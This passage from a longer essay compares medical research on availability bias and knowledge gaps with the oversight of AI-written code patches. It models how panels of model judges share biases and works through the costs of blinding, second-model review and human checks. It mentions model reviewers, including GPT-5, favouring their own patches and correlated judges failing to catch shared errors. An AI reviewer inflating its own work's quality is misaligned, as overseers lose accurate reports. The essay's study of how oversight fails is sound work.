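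Reviewers of malpractice cases already know that something went wrong. Experts looking for biases in otherwise identical case histories found twice as many when the diagnosis had turned out to be wrong. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, add that a review of past errors can show what went wrong in a doctor's reasoning but not why. For example, a doctor might wrongly diagnose sepsis because she does not know that a certain blood disorder can look similar, and a reviewer could easily record this as poor reasoning.

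Trials of training against bias have mostly been disappointing. Royce and colleagues blame the design of some trials. In one, residents told to be thorough were no more accurate than those told to be quick, but the thorough group spent only about 20 seconds longer on each case and had not been taught about biases. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a more encouraging study, in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a control group. But the five test cases had common biases built into them, so the test closely matched the teaching.

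More reasoning does not seem to fix bias in models either. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort made two judges slightly more accurate at checking whether answers followed instructions, but did not reduce their self-preference.

Adding knowledge has worked better. In one trial, a checklist of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved doctors' accuracy, while a checklist of questions about bias had no significant benefit. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* describes a randomised trial with 91 residents in Brazil. Availability bias is the tendency to choose a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, for example because the doctor has just seen it. Residents first practised telling similar diseases apart, with feedback. A week later, the researchers tried to bias them towards a wrong diagnosis. Mamede and colleagues report that the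 practice made residents less susceptible to the bias.

Mamede and colleagues then studied how knowledge and bias interact. They showed 62 residents in the Netherlands cases of certain diseases, then asked them to diagnose eight new cases. Four of the new cases resembled the diseases they had just seen but had different causes. Afterwards, the residents were shown a series of findings and had two seconds to decide whether each belonged to a disease. The researchers divided the residents into two groups by how well they knew the findings that distinguish similar diseases. The table shows how many of the four lookalike cases residents misdiagnosed as the disease they had seen earlier.

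| | Less specific knowledge | More specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Had just seen the similar disease | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Had not just seen it | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Seeing a similar disease seems to have misled only the residents with less knowledge. Both groups took about the same time, so the better-informed residents did not resist the bias by thinking for longer. The evidence is not conclusive, because the increase from 0.61 to 0.97 narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06) and the residents' knowledge was not randomly assigned. The trial in Brazil did randomise the training, and its results are consistent with this finding.

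If this is right, many of these errors had two causes, and removing either would have prevented the error, so the question of which cause is to blame has no single answer. Royce and colleagues concede that training against bias is unlikely to help in the short term when knowledge is missing. Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, still attributes errors to a lack of access to the right knowledge, which could include failing to recall something the doctor knows. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and knowledge deficits contribute to a comparable degree.

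The medical trials suggest that an overseer who cannot tell the causes apart will do better by giving reviewers information than by warning them about bias. The trials provide weaker evidence about blinding, which removes the source of a bias instead of asking the reviewer to resist it.

### Which operations remove which errors

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, offers a way to predict what a remedy will leave behind. The model breaks a reviewer's score into parts:

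score = true quality + bias everyone shares + bias the panel shares + reviewer's own bias + noise

A reviewer's bias stays the same from one judgment to the next, while noise changes each time. Models with the same training data would have a large panel bias. The table shows how each part changes when an overseer averages scores.

| What the overseer averages | Noise | Reviewer's own bias | Bias the panel shares | Bias everyone shares |
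|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated scores from one reviewer | Shrinks | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Scores from several similar reviewers | Shrinks | Shrinks | Stays | Stays |
| Scores from reviewers with different training | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks | Stays |

"Bias" here includes distorted judgment and knowledge gaps. Repeating the review any number of times would not correct GPT-5's leniency towards its own patches or Imran's reading of "30 days", whereas lapses behave more like noise.

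Averaging can also make a panel look more reliable than it is, because the scores can become much more consistent while staying almost as biased. Arbuzov considers twelve reviewers whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts the noise to 29% of one reviewer's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent reviewers would.

A different problem arises when a developer generates many patches and keeps the one that reviewers rate highest, because the winner is likely to be one they overrated. Arbuzov calculates the size of this error for 20 equally good models ranked by a jury of model judges. With one judge, the winner's score is too high by 2.09 log-odds, the unit used for quality in the calculation. Ten judges with unrelated biases reduce the error to 0.66, but ten whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07. Adding more judges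 with that correlation cannot bring it below 0.89.

That floor is proportional to σ√*ρ*, where σ is the typical size of a judge's bias and *ρ* is the correlation between the judges' biases. In Arbuzov's example, σ is 0.5 and *ρ* is 0.9. If a developer switches to judges from other families with a *ρ* of only 0.5 but a σ of 0.7, the floor rises slightly, to 0.92. Switching to less correlated judges lowers the floor only if they are not much more biased than the old ones.

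Some biases matter only for certain kinds of decision. A reviewer that overrates every patch by the same amount will still rank them correctly, but it will approve too many against a fixed pass mark. A developer could avoid this error by asking the reviewer which of several patches is best, although the best of them may still be faulty.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Arbuzov has not estimated the biases of any real panel. The only comparison with real data uses a conference that sent the same papers to two committees in 2014. The model predicted that one committee would reject 48.1% of the papers the other accepted, and the actual figure was 49.5%. But the prediction used the measured correlation between the committees' scores, so this is not a strong test.

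### The case for skipping the diagnosis

Someone could accept all of this and still reject the fifth premise, because the overseer doesn't need to know whether distorted judgment or knowledge gaps are more common. A capable reviewer from another developer, combined with outside checks such as tests or a contract, addresses both. The UT Austin lecture teaches a similar approach, and Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several models as judges and giving less weight to a judge when the text is very familiar to it.

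This view is attractive because careful diagnosis takes a lot of work, and the answer may not hold for the next version of the model. If many errors have two causes, as the medical research suggests, there may also be no exact division between them.

Defenders of the fifth premise can reply that the full package costs more. If most misses would disappear in a new session, a developer who uses the full package is paying for a second model and human checks to fix a problem that could be fixed almost for free.

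The package can also leave shared errors uncorrected. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that every model's program had failed, so any "pass" verdict was wrong. Judges from five model families still agreed more than chance would predict about which programs to pass. Voting significantly reduced self-preference for four of the five judges on programming tasks, but for none on instruction-following.

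It is also unclear what kind of panel works best. Pombal and colleagues conclude that the judges' accuracy matters more than the variety of model families, but their analysis does not show which panels reduce bias most. It used the average self-preference of the individual members, not that of the panel's joint verdict, and panels with more accurate members had a higher average.

Finally, a developer who applies several remedies at once cannot tell how much each one helped. Suppose a developer adds a second model and a better test suite at the same time, and missed errors fall from 100 to 30. If the price of the second model later doubles, the developer will not know whether dropping it would bring back 5 errors or 50. The developer could find out by switching off one part at a time on a sample of patches, but this only postpones the diagnosis.

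### What a diagnosis is worth

An invented example shows when each side is right. A developer who can choose only one remedy expects self-review to miss 100 errors in the next 1,000 patches, and each error caught would save £200. Either distorted judgment causes 80 of these misses and knowledge gaps cause 20, or the reverse. Blinding catches 75% of the misses caused by distorted judgment and none of those caused by knowledge gaps. A second model catches 75% and 40%, respectively, and people who check every patch against the contract catch 90% of both.

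| Remedy | Cost | Errors caught if most are distorted judgment | Net saving | Errors caught if most are knowledge gaps | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | £200 | 60 | £11,800 | 15 | £2,800 |
| Second model | £3,000 | 68 | £10,600 | 47 | £6,400 |
| Human checks | £10,000 | 90 | £8,000 | 90 | £8,000 |

If the two mixes are equally likely, the average saving is £8,500 for the second model, £8,000 for human checks and £7,300 for blinding. A developer who skips the diagnosis should therefore buy the second model, even though it is not the best choice under either mix.

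A perfect diagnosis would let the developer choose blinding in one case and human checks in the other, for an average saving of £9,900. That is £1,400 more than the best choice without a diagnosis would save, so £1,400 is the most a diagnosis can be worth. A diagnosis that is right only 80% of the time is worth £500. Collecting and confirming enough errors to make the diagnosis could easily cost more than that. But if the same diagnosis guided the review of 20,000 similar patches, and the costs grew in proportion, these values would rise to £28,000 and £10,000.

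The cost of an error matters as much as the number of patches. Under both mixes, blinding would be the best choice if each error cost £50, and human checks would be best if each cost £1,000. In either case, the diagnosis would be worthless because it could not change the decision. With these numbers, the diagnosis has value only when an error costs between about £88 and £327.

If the developer can combine remedies, they should start with blinding, without waiting for a diagnosis. Blinding is worthwhile if it catches a single error, and it would catch about 15 even under the less favourable mix of causes. The exception is when a new session would discard something the reviewer needs, such as a customer's message about working days.

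The harder decision is whether to add human checks. Assuming people would also catch everything blinding catches, they would find another 30 errors if most misses come from distorted judgment, or 75 if most are knowledge gaps. At £200 per error, those extra catches are worth £6,000 or £15,000, and the checks cost £10,000, so the diagnosis could change the decision. The blinded reviews already provide some evidence about the cause. If they catch about 60 errors that the original session missed, human checks are probably not worth buying. If they catch only 15, human checks are probably worth buying, unless there were far fewer than 100 errors to find.

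Mistaking knowledge gaps for distorted judgment is more dangerous than the reverse. If most misses are knowledge gaps and the developer relies on blinding, the loss is £5,200 and 85 errors reach customers instead of 10. When most misses come from distorted judgment, the developer wastes £3,800 by paying for human checks instead of blinding, but fewer errors reach customers (10 instead of 40).

The second mistake is also harder to notice. The blinded reviewer approves the faulty patches without knowing who wrote them, so its approval looks impartial. If this persuades the developer to cancel a spot check that would have caught another 20 errors, the loss grows by £4,000, minus the cost of the spot check. Imran's refund code would then have passed his tests and a blinded review, and nobody would have compared it with the contract.
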